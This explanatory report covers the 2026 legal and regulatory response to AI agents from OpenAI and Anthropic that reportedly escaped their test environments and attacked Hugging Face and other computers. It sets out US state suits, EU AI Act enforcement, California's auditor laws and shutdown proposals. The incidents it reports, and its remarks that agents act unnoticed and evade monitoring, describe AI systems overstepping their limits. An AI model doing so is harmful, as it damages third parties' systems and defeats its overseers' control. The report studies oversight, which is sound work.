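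### Pressure from elsewhere

Other authorities and groups have also acted, with very different powers.

| Action | What it could obtain | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| 15 other states' demand that OpenAI preserve its Hugging Face records | Evidence for later investigations or lawsuits | Changes nothing about how OpenAI tests |
| Chatbot lawsuits by at least eight states | Fines, damages and changes to ChatGPT | Concern harm to users, not escaped agents |
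| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) inquiry | Documents from several developers, and possibly settlements | Can take years |
| Advocacy groups' lawsuit to halt development | An order to stop | Private groups usually have to show that they were injured |
| Australian parliamentary inquiry | Public evidence and proposals for new laws | Little power over documents and witnesses in the United States |

The demand to preserve records matters because training and testing produce huge quantities of logs that a company would otherwise routinely delete. A company that destroys evidence after such a warning risks court penalties. The demand also makes the Californian case more important, since a ruling against OpenAI there would give the other 15 states a model to follow.

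The chatbot cases concern more familiar harms. According to the Associated Press, the states say ChatGPT has hurt children, given adults dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to kill themselves or hurt others. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving it. Damages are easier to prove when there are identifiable victims than in a case about what escaped agents might do next.

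Florida's chatbot suit, filed on 1 June, shows how much a state can ask for under general law. The Florida Attorney General relies on a deceptive-practices statute and calls ChatGPT a public nuisance. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists ten claims, including negligence and strict liability, which can make a company pay for a defective product even if it took care. The state wants up to $10,000 per violation, four times California's figure, and it has sued Sam Altman personally. A chief executive may take a claim against himself more seriously than a fine the company can easily afford.

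These suits could change how OpenAI designs and releases ChatGPT. They give OpenAI almost no reason to change how it contains unreleased models, because the people in those cases were harmed by a product they used.

The FTC's inquiry has the widest reach of the American actions. A commission official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that it covered Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, so the complaint about being singled out doesn't apply here. Myrow describes the inquiry as a response to the Hugging Face attack, though Axios reported that it had begun before OpenAI disclosed its role. In *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, Duball sees both this inquiry and Bonta's subpoena as part of a rise in formal investigations. The commission can compare several developers' internal records, which no state has done. But in July it proposed that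 federal regulation should override some state AI laws, and a slow federal inquiry could be used to argue that the states should wait.

The advocacy groups are asking for the most drastic remedy, a halt to work at a large company. A court would have to weigh speculative harm to the plaintiffs against certain harm to the company, and judges rarely order such a halt before a trial. Bonta does not have to show that he was harmed himself, and he is asking for safer testing, which a judge could order without deciding whether anyone should build such models.

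The Australian inquiry has the least direct power over OpenAI. A parliamentary committee cannot order a company in San Francisco to rebuild its test systems, but it can ask officials what the agents reached and when OpenAI told them. Parliament can also set conditions for selling in Australia, a market OpenAI presumably wants to keep.

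## August–December 2026: the EU AI Office begins enforcement

On 2 August 2026, three weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the European Commission gained powers over frontier developers that no American state has. Its AI Office can demand a developer's documents, test its models and call for a model's withdrawal from the European market. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses without first persuading a judge, as California must. By early December, the only power the Commission had publicly used was the power to ask developers questions.

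### Duties under the Act and the code

The AI Act's duties for model providers had already applied for a year. Under Article 53, a provider must document how it trained and tested its model and what the evaluations found, and the AI Office can request this documentation. The provider must also tell companies that build products on the model what it can and cannot do. Its copyright policy must include a way to identify works whose rights holders have refused to allow data mining, and its public summary of the training content must be "sufficiently detailed" and follow the AI Office's template. A provider that releases its model, including the weights, under a free and open licence is exempt from the documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

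Article 55 places extra duties on providers of models with systemic risk. A provider must test its model with state-of-the-art methods, including attacks on the model's safeguards. It must assess and reduce risks, including those from the model's development as well as its release or use. It must also report serious incidents "without undue delay", secure both the model and the hardware, and notify the Commission that it has or is developing such a model. The text of the article is on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk.

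Signatories of the voluntary Code of Practice send the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model. A developer that hasn't signed must explain to the European Commission how it will fulfil the same duties by other "adequate means". According to the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, it must do so in a report. Signing gives a developer a known route to compliance, and the Commission must take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. But signing doesn't make a developer immune from enforcement, since under the Act only a formal European technical standard can create a legal presumption that a company complies.

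Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI all signed the code of practice (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Meta refused, so it has to show separately how it meets all the duties. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to do this for transparency and copyright.

Providers have more time, until 2 August 2027, to bring a model into compliance if they put it on the European market before 2 August 2025. This should matter little for the leading developers, which replace their models every few months, but it could help a smaller company that still sells an old one.

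### Four powers and their conditions

The Commission's powers over model providers are in Article 91, Article 92, Article 93 and Article 101 of the Act.

| Article | What the Commission can do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | It must need them to assess compliance, and must state the legal basis, the purpose, the deadline and the possible fines |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, with access through an API (a connection for software) or other means, including source code; appoint independent experts | The AI Office must consult the member states' AI Board, and either the answers under Article 91 were insufficient or it is investigating a systemic risk |
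| 93 | Call for steps to comply, for measures to reduce a risk, or for the model's restriction, withdrawal or recall | The step must be necessary and appropriate; for measures to reduce a risk, an evaluation must have raised a "serious and substantiated concern" |
| 101 | Fine the provider up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The breach must be intentional or negligent, and the provider must get the preliminary findings and a chance to reply |

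Before using any of the first three powers, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers in these talks to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that commitment binding and close the matter. Such a commitment resembles the agreement California's attorney general got from OpenAI in 2025, but the Commission can seek commitments from any developer of a systemic-risk model, whatever its corporate history.

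Article 93 refers to "requests", but the Commission can fine a developer that ignores one. The Commission cannot itself switch off a model. A developer can challenge a fine in the Court of Justice of the European Union, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

The conditions would complicate a case like the July attack. If the AI Office concluded from OpenAI's answers that the company's test environments were unsafe, the Commission could fine OpenAI for breaching Article 55 after hearing its reply to the findings. Making OpenAI build a better environment would take longer. The clause that lets the Commission call for steps to comply covers Articles 53 and 54 but not Article 55, so officials would first have to evaluate the model and find a serious concern. They could call for the model's withdrawal without doing so, but a court would probably ask why they hadn't tested it. Evaluating a model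 is also an indirect way to inspect the environment in which a company tests it.

Officials can evaluate a model without sending questions first if they are investigating a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the Scientific Panel. The panel has 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission's rules for the panel require at least a simple majority of its members to back an alert.

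Detailed rules for evaluations and fines took effect on 10 August 2026, as the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* notes. They cover the choice of experts, the developer's right to see the Commission's file and the time limits for bringing a case. According to the law firm CMS, the draft would let the Commission demand a model's weights and access to the infrastructure that hosts it. That is far more than Italy's data-protection authority examined in its case against ChatGPT, and California's SB 53 gives officials no comparable power.

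### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. A commentary published by Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but that can't be right, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that the requests had gone out. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post about the requests that weekend by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, quoted in Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026).

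The requests were almost certainly binding, since they went to model providers and concerned their duties under the Act. Mätzler says they were nonetheless titled "Simple request for information". TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA* reported that the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, used much the same words when he declined to name the recipients. For some finished AI systems that the AI Office supervises, a company may ignore a "simple" request, although it risks a fine if it answers misleadingly. Article 91, which governs requests to model providers, makes no such distinction. It requires the provider to answer, and the Commission can fine it for silence as well as for a false or incomplete reply.

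More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received questions. Mondaq's commentary gives this figure for the copyright questions alone. But Virkkunen later said that about ten companies with the most advanced models got questions on safety and about 20 got questions on copyright, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. So the figure of more than 30 is probably the total for both groups.

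The safety questions covered practices that outsiders find hard to observe. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* explains that the Commission wanted evidence of how developers stop people, or other AI systems, from stealing a model. It also asked what access they give outside evaluators, what they do about the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Virkkunen said the Commission had enclosed guidance on carrying out external evaluations. The guidance could be as useful as the questions, because developers can no longer say they didn't know what kind of evaluation the regulator expected.

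The Commission sent the copyright questions to companies that had published no detailed summary of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. It told them to supply the summary and explain how they comply with copyright law. This is the easiest part of the Act to enforce, since anyone can check whether a summary is on a company's website, and the Commission could prove a breach without testing a model. A company whose model was on sale before August 2025 can answer that it has until 2027 to comply, but the others have no obvious excuse.

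### What the Commission knew about the July attack

In September the Commission would not say whether OpenAI and Anthropic had received the requests for information. Virkkunen confirmed in October that they had, as cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reported. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying Euronews, linked the requests directly to the companies' escaped agents and said the AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient.

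Virkkunen gave a more precise account to reporters in Lisbon on 9 November. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she said the earlier requests had asked the largest companies about outside testing and monitoring in general. The AI Office did not send OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about the incidents until 6 November, almost four months after the attack on Hugging Face.

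The Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, which had affected Europe and which models had caused them. It also asked how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and security, and about reports that new models are harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026).

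Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, had complained in the summer that the EU learned of the attack from a corporate blog post. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that he urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small European technology firms, called Europe's response "silence".

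In Lisbon, Virkkunen said that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents to the AI Office as the Act requires. But she conceded that the reports gave no overall picture and that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's account does not include the dates of the reports, so she and Benifei could both be right. Who heard first matters less for the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI went public a day after discovering its role, and even an immediate report would have given Brussels very little notice.

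The cases that the Commission found in newspapers are more troubling. Virkkunen's explanation was that companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. If a developer knew of a serious incident and failed to report it promptly, it may have broken Article 55. If it didn't know, it complied with the reporting rule but may have failed in its duty under the same article to assess and control the risk. California's reporting law also depends on what a company notices, but its text contains no general duty to reduce the risk.

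### Whether the Act reaches a test

The companies' best defence may be that the Act didn't apply. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers dispute the Act's reach. Its definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". A developer could argue that this exclusion covers an experimental model in a hacking test.

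The Commission has some good answers. Article 55 expressly covers systemic risks from a model's development, and the clause would have little effect if a developer's duties began only at release. One of the two OpenAI models in the July test had already been released, so the exemption would not clearly apply to it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* also counts some purely internal uses as putting a model on the market, such as processes that are essential for providing a product to customers. A company that already relies on an unreleased model to build or run its services might therefore fall under the Act. This would cover some of the internal use that most other rules miss, though a one-off safety test would still be hard to describe as essential to a product.

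In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. That theory relies on the word "development" in Article 55. It seems strongest for a model already on sale or close to release, and weakest for one the developer never meant to sell.

The Commission would also have to connect the incidents to Europe, because Article 55 concerns systemic risk "at Union level". That is probably why it asked which European organisations the agents had affected. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, says that AI systems attacked European computers during such incidents, but the letter is a campaign document and the companies' replies are confidential.

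Finally, OpenAI's attack took place three weeks before the Commission's powers began. The duties were already in force, so the Commission can argue that it is enforcing an existing law, but the companies may object to fines for anything they did before August. That objection would not apply to a false answer to the November questions.

### Staff, expertise and access

A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams at the end of July, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigns for stricter oversight, counted about 35 people working on enforcement. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, if the EU's 2027 budget allows. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose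 models by 2030. Even if all the new posts went to the compliance and safety teams, the two teams would have 110 people in total.

These numbers are small but not hopeless, since only about ten companies have models advanced enough for the safety questions to apply. Three or four capable specialists for each company could learn a good deal about its practices. It is harder to hire people who can judge whether a developer's tests have revealed a model's full hacking ability, because the developer can probably pay them much more. The AI Office has some outside help from the Scientific Panel and from its lead scientific adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate.

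Before August, officials could examine a model only if the developer agreed. Virkkunen told the European Parliament that access would become mandatory "where necessary" once the new powers applied, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work*. The question had arisen over Anthropic's Mythos model, and the company had offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to it. Access is of little use without a safe place to test models, particularly after the summer's accidents. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), relaying a report by the German technology site Heise, says the Commission is building its own secure test environments. By early December, there was no public sign that the Commission had begun an evaluation under Article 92.

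Until it does, officials mostly have to rely on what developers tell them. The second demand in the open letter to EU leaders is for the EU to be able to verify companies' claims about matters such as the computation they use and the results of their evaluations. The amount of computation helps determine whether a model carries the extra duties. The letter's signatories include Pour Demain, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and two members of the European Parliament, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper.

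Employees could provide some of this verification. In August the AI Office opened a whistleblower tool that lets people who work with model providers report breaches anonymously and answer follow-up questions. A separate channel takes complaints from companies that build on another company's model. According to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), the general complaint form for the public excludes breaches of model providers' duties. Someone who suspects that a developer skipped its risk assessment therefore has a dedicated way to report it only if they work with a model provider or build products on the model.

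According to 高, only eight member states had told the Commission their single contact point for the Act by March 2026, though the deadline was August 2025. The delay mainly weakens enforcement against employers and banks that use AI. It matters much less for frontier developers, because the AI Office supervises their models directly. This direct supervision also avoids the one-stop-shop problem that undid Italy's fine against OpenAI. If an AI agent attacks a hospital or ministry, however, national officials will probably still be the first to hear from the victim.

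### American pressure and two earlier cases

The companies most exposed to the AI Act's heavier duties are mostly American, and President Trump has repeatedly accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms. In July 2026 the Commission announced fines totalling €890 million against Google for breaking the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest online platforms. Trump said the EU was "robbing" American companies and would pay "a very big price".

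The Commission began enforcing the model rules in August anyway and sent its first requests within the month. In September, Google changed how it displays search results so that they no longer favoured its other services, according to etailment. A fine from Brussels seems to have helped change a major American product despite threats from Washington.

That success may not carry over to frontier models. Anyone can see from a search page whether Google has put its own services at the top. Checking whether OpenAI properly assessed the risk of an escape requires logs and internal messages, which makes it easier for a company to dispute the facts and for its government to call the case political. Google also can't easily give up its European search business, but a developer could delay launching a new model in Europe, and European companies that wanted the model would then press the Commission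 to give way.

The Commission's case over Grok, xAI's chatbot, concerned more visible harm. In January 2026 the Commission opened a formal investigation into the social network X after manipulated sexual images, and possibly images of child abuse, appeared there. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* recounts that it used the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms. That law already applied to X, but the Commission's powers over model providers had not yet begun. The EU has since banned AI systems that generate such images, effective 2 December 2026.

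Both cases suggest that American ownership doesn't put a company out of the Commission's reach. But when the Commission opened the Grok investigation, the pictures were in public view and had obvious victims, some possibly children, and few politicians would have defended the pictures. Europeans would be much less angry about a hacking test that hit an American platform. The Commission's caution with OpenAI and Anthropic is equally consistent with fear of retaliation and with a small office still learning how to build a case, and the available evidence doesn't settle which matters more.

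The American elections in November may have eased the pressure slightly. Uuk cites a Financial Times report that the EU, hoping for a weaker Trump, renewed its efforts to negotiate a global agreement on AI. But Trump still controls much of American trade policy. Europe also depends on American models, so ordering a model's withdrawal would hurt Europe itself. This is one reason Virkkunen wants Europe to develop its own models faster.

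### Dialogue or early sanctions

The AI Office prefers to start with technical talks with developers, which the Commission calls "a first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. The Commission says that in one important way nothing would change in August, and that it would use its formal powers where these talks were "not sufficient".

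There is a sensible case for this approach. The duties are new, and "adequate" cybersecurity, for example, has no settled meaning for a company whose own product may attack other people's computers. Engineers tend to explain more in a technical meeting than lawyers do in a written reply. If the Commission fined a developer on weak evidence and lost in court, it would damage its authority over other developers. The approach also fits Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid, since the AI Office can still impose harsher sanctions.

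Edwin Weijdema, an executive at the software company Veeam, told Help Net Security that he expected corrective orders to outnumber large penalties in the first year. He thought an order to stop using a system until someone proved it compliant could hurt a company more than a single fine.

The argument for acting early is that companies are watching what the AI Office tolerates. Touzet told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". Before August, her organisation and others had urged the Commission to use its powers confidently and concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. The November letter asked the Commission to follow its questions with the whole series of measures, from evaluations to removal from the market and fines. Its signatories believe that the newest models have already made the risk much greater, and waiting is riskier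 when a company releases a stronger model every few months. Virkkunen herself has said that a company which calls its own system very dangerous shouldn't put it on the market.

I find the case for a quick, large fine over the July attack weak, because the law on internal testing is unsettled and the Commission has only recently received the companies' answers. It has a much better case for acting quickly on the answers. If a developer leaves out incidents or sends old blog posts, as California alleges OpenAI did in reply to its subpoenas, the Commission can fine it for an incomplete reply without first deciding whether the Act covers a test. It can also treat insufficient answers as grounds for an evaluation. Either step would show developers that they have to answer properly, which officials need them to do before attempting anything more ambitious.

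The copyright requests are another modest place for the AI Office to start enforcement. A fine would be unlikely to end a productive dialogue with a company that had taken no part in the talks, published no summary and then ignored a binding request.

Bloomberg's sources said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December, though the decision could slip to January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Opening proceedings would not establish that either company had broken the law. If the Commission opens them by the end of January, it will still have acted within the six months that Touzet considered decisive.

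## September–December 2026: auditors, a White House accord and new bills

In the autumn of 2026, officials in Brussels and California were still trying to learn from OpenAI what its agents had done. A developer decides which tests to run, which results to publish and, unless a court orders otherwise, which logs to hand over. Officials can rarely tell what is missing. Outside auditors could examine the company's records and models directly, but they usually depend on the company for their fee, their access or both.

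### California regulates auditors without requiring audits

On 9 September Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors. AB 1405 requires them to register with the state. SB 813 lets those with more expertise apply for a state credential as an "independent verification organization", or IVO. According to Mondaq, no other state had regulated who may audit AI.

From 1 January 2029, *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) forbids anyone to sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. The term means an audit of the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company needs to comply with state law. A laboratory that only tests whether a model can help make a weapon may therefore not have to register.

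SB 813 uses the same definition. An earlier draft, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), covered audits of whether the model itself met minimum requirements for safety, reliability or security. The change shifted the audit towards the company's procedures, which are easier to check but can look fine even when the model is dangerous.

AB 1405 has four main rules on independence:

- An auditor may not have a financial or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its judgement, though an ordinary fee doesn't count as one.
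- It may not audit a system or process that it designed or ran for the developer.
- It may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had a significant role at the developer in the matter under audit.
- Nobody may seek or accept a job with the developer while working on the audit.

An earlier draft would have barred auditors from joining the developer for 12 months after the audit. Under the final text they can apply as soon as they finish, so an auditor hoping for a well-paid job at OpenAI has a reason to be lenient.

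Under SB 813, a developer may pay an IVO at market rates, but the payment must not depend on the result. Both laws also let a developer go without an audit. This is explicit in SB 813, and *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes the framework as voluntary.

If a developer does hire an auditor, the auditor must give the developer a signed report with the results, the supporting evidence and suggested remedies for any faults. The report must also describe material gaps in the auditor's access, which should make it harder for a developer to hide the worst files and still get a clean report. But AB 1405 doesn't require either of them to send the report to the state, or the developer to fix the faults. IVOs must report every year to the state and the legislature, but these reports cover their own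 methods, governance and funding, not their findings about clients.

The California Chamber of Commerce objected that regulation was premature. Its representative told a hearing on AB 1405 that AI auditing had no objective standards, so a registry would encourage audits of questionable quality, according to Citizen Portal. The final law does little to answer this objection, since it tells auditors to follow widely recognised standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available".

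An earlier version of SB 813 would have created a state commission to write the standards, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Lawmakers dropped the commission and told the Government Operations Agency, an existing department, to convene working groups instead. The groups must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The groups will probably need the engineers' knowledge, but this means the companies will again help write the standards used to judge them.

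### What an audit is worth in court

No developer has to buy an audit, so the main incentive to get one is its effect on lawsuits. SB 813 originally offered a much larger reward than its final version does.

Under an early version of the bill, a private body approved by the attorney general could have certified a model as safe. If an AI agent using that model damaged a hospital's computers and the hospital sued, the developer would have had an affirmative defence: it could escape liability by proving that the model was certified at the time of the damage. A later version replaced this with a rebuttable presumption, under which the court would have assumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the hospital showed otherwise.

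The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), is weaker still. A developer's audit under a standard identified by the state is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the lawsuit, so a judge or jury can weigh it with the other evidence.

This retreat was sensible, because a certificate that protected developers from almost any claim would have given them a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier. But the smaller reward also gives them less reason to have an audit, and an audit can hurt them in court. The hospital's lawyers could request the full report. If it showed that the developer had ignored a warning about the fault that caused the damage, it would be strong evidence of carelessness. A developer worried about this may decide not to have an audit.

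According to Mondaq, an audit may still give a company some protection, and it suggests that investors ask whether a company has had one. Investors' questions might create more demand for audits than the liability clause, because investors can ask before anything goes wrong.

### Newsom's order and the November proposals

On 18 September Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26, which requires the Government Operations Agency to publish its criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027, eight months before SB 813's deadline. The agency must also complete key work on the auditor registry by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. The order cannot amend AB 1405, so unregistered auditors may keep working until 2029.

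The order also asked for advice on stronger laws. TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* lists ideas under study, including placing IVOs inside developers' laboratories, having them verify the safety frameworks and risk assessments that SB 53 requires, and treating losses of control such as the Hugging Face attack as reportable incidents. Another idea was a "kill switch" for shutting a model down in an emergency. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* notes that Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a bill with a shutdown requirement, two years earlier.

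Newsom appointed four advisers, including Gillian Hadfield, whose proposal for licensed private regulators closely resembles what followed. Another adviser, the former White House technology official Jason Goldman, said the order addressed who verifies a laboratory's safety claims (Newsroom America, *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight*, 2026).

The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated 16 November, and Newsom presented it two days later. Its proposals would make California's voluntary arrangement compulsory.

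| | SB 813 and AB 1405 | November recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Must a large developer have an audit? | No | Yes, during training, development and deployment |
| Who chooses the auditor? | The developer | Possibly the state |
| Who pays? | The developer | The developer, with a surcharge for public computing |
| What can the auditor inspect? | Whatever the developer agrees to show | Models, with "sufficient" access |
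| Who sees the findings? | The developer | State regulators, without redactions |
| What can follow a bad finding? | The auditor suggests a remedy, and the developer can ignore it | A shutdown order, if the danger is catastrophic and imminent |

The state would write the baseline standards itself, according to Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Licensed IVOs would turn those standards into tests, and the state could revoke the licence of any IVO that lost its independence or expertise. This would address the weakness of SB 53, under which each developer writes the rules it must follow.

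Officials could order a shutdown if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that people would lose control of a model. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order when the danger passed. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's June export order against Anthropic had no such published standard.

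A shutdown power helps only if somebody notices the danger in time. OpenAI learned of its agents' attack on Hugging Face only after it was over. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes another recommendation, which would give developers 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical safety incident. Even that deadline, counted from when OpenAI discovered the attack, would have fallen a day after the company told the public. An auditor who was already reading the test logs might have seen the agents leave their enclosure in time to stop the attack.

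The report would also let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input, and make developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. Nobody outside a company can observe this work, so a cap would depend heavily on auditors with access to the company's computing records.

### Illinois and the companies' promises

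Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to undergo annual audits from 2028, even if they would rather not know about their faults. Lawmakers had removed this requirement from frontier bills in California and New York.

A yearly audit suits the parts of a company that change slowly, such as its security, its lines of responsibility and the way it isolates dangerous tests. It is a poor check on any particular model, because a developer may release several between audits. The duty should at least create steady work for auditors, which California's registry does not. It may also reduce some duplication, since SB 813 requires California's agency to accept, where practicable, audits that companies prepared for similar requirements elsewhere.

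On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covered internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but no court can enforce it.

The accord asks companies to have an external auditor. This is more definite than the White House commitments of 2023, which included promises to "prioritise" research. But since no law enforces the accord, a signatory can still choose an auditor it likes, limit what the auditor may see and keep an unwelcome report to itself. Trump also said he would name someone to oversee the accord. That person could embarrass a company that broke its commitments but could not fine it.

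SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk may give the accord some force that its text lacks. If a company falsely told the public that an independent auditor had checked its controls against such risks, the attorney general could sue.

Two developers had made a similar promise earlier that month. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer. Anthropic committed to hosting them whatever its rivals did, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI.

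Embedded evaluators could see much more than an auditor who visits once a year. They could follow a model through training and internal use, the stages that public rules cover least. METR's investigation of the July attack gives some idea of what outsiders can find, but it came after the attack. An embedded evaluator could object before a dangerous test began, although this would frustrate a company that wanted to move quickly.

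Anthropic and OpenAI still control the arrangement. No law requires them to accept an evaluator they dislike, let the evaluator report a problem to officials, or delay a release because of a problem. They can also end the arrangement, much as Anthropic ended its pledge to pause.

At a California Senate hearing in October, Rif Saurous of METR said that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories because they want the laboratories to keep working with them, CalMatters reported. A nonprofit can feel that pressure even if it takes no fee, because it can't evaluate anything without access. Rules about payment therefore won't be enough to make evaluators independent. Evaluators also need a right to return to a laboratory after writing a report it dislikes.

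### What Enron and Gujarat teach about auditors

One supporter of AB 1405 argued at a hearing on the bill that "businesses would not work without audited financial statements", according to Citizen Portal. Financial auditing is the obvious model for auditing AI, and its most famous failure involved a lack of auditor independence.

The American energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts in partnerships that it kept off its balance sheet. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts, even though Andersen's staff were licensed accountants with a professional code. Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing Enron in 2000 and another $27 million from consulting and other work for it. Disputing the accounts could have cost the firm both sources of income.

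Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It banned auditors from selling most consulting services to companies they audit, and it required a listed company's independent directors, rather than its executives, to choose the auditor. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regularly inspects audit firms and can punish them.

The White House accord has the same outline of internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but it lacks the public inspector. California's laws also lack most of what a public inspector would provide. The Government Operations Agency may investigate an AI auditor after receiving a complaint, and can remove it from the registry or refer it to the attorney general. AB 1405 doesn't require the agency to inspect auditors' work routinely. Complaints will be rare if only the auditor and a satisfied client read an audit.

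AB 1405 also treats licensed accountants as independent if they follow their profession's own rules, and leaves investigations of them to the California Board of Accountancy. This is defensible, because accountants have more experience with independence rules than most AI evaluators do. But a large accounting firm could then audit a frontier developer largely under rules written for other kinds of work.

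Financial audits still have serious deficiencies despite public inspection. The oversight board's staff estimated that 46 percent of the audits they reviewed in 2023 had at least one, usually that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. The board selects many audits because they are risky, so the figure overstates the problem across the profession. It is still high for a field with settled standards and two decades of inspections, neither of which AI auditing has.

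Under Sarbanes-Oxley, companies still paid their auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested a bolder remedy in a field experiment with the environmental regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). The regulator already required industrial plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under this system, auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit when the true readings were higher.

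The researchers changed the auditors' incentives for a random group of plants. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accuracy. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant had met the limit, and the plants polluted less.

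This strongly supports the suggestion in California's November report that state officials, rather than developers, might assign evaluations to auditors. But the researchers introduced several changes together, so random assignment may not account for the whole effect. Repeating the measurements probably mattered a good deal, and that is much easier with chimney smoke than with an AI model. If two competent teams disagree about whether a model could escape its test environment, there may be no measurement that settles the matter. To find out whether an auditor had gone easy on a developer, California would need a second team to repeat at least some evaluations with the same access as the first.

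The state would also have trouble assigning auditors to developers they had not worked for before, because there are so few companies and qualified evaluators. It could still stop a developer from dropping an auditor who had written a harsh report.

### Bills after the November elections

By the start of December, Congress had passed no law requiring audits of frontier developers. The FRONTIER Act, the preemption bill introduced in July, could block both Illinois's audits and California's plans for compulsory audits. Representative Lori Trahan's later proposal would override only weaker state laws, so states could still require strict audits.

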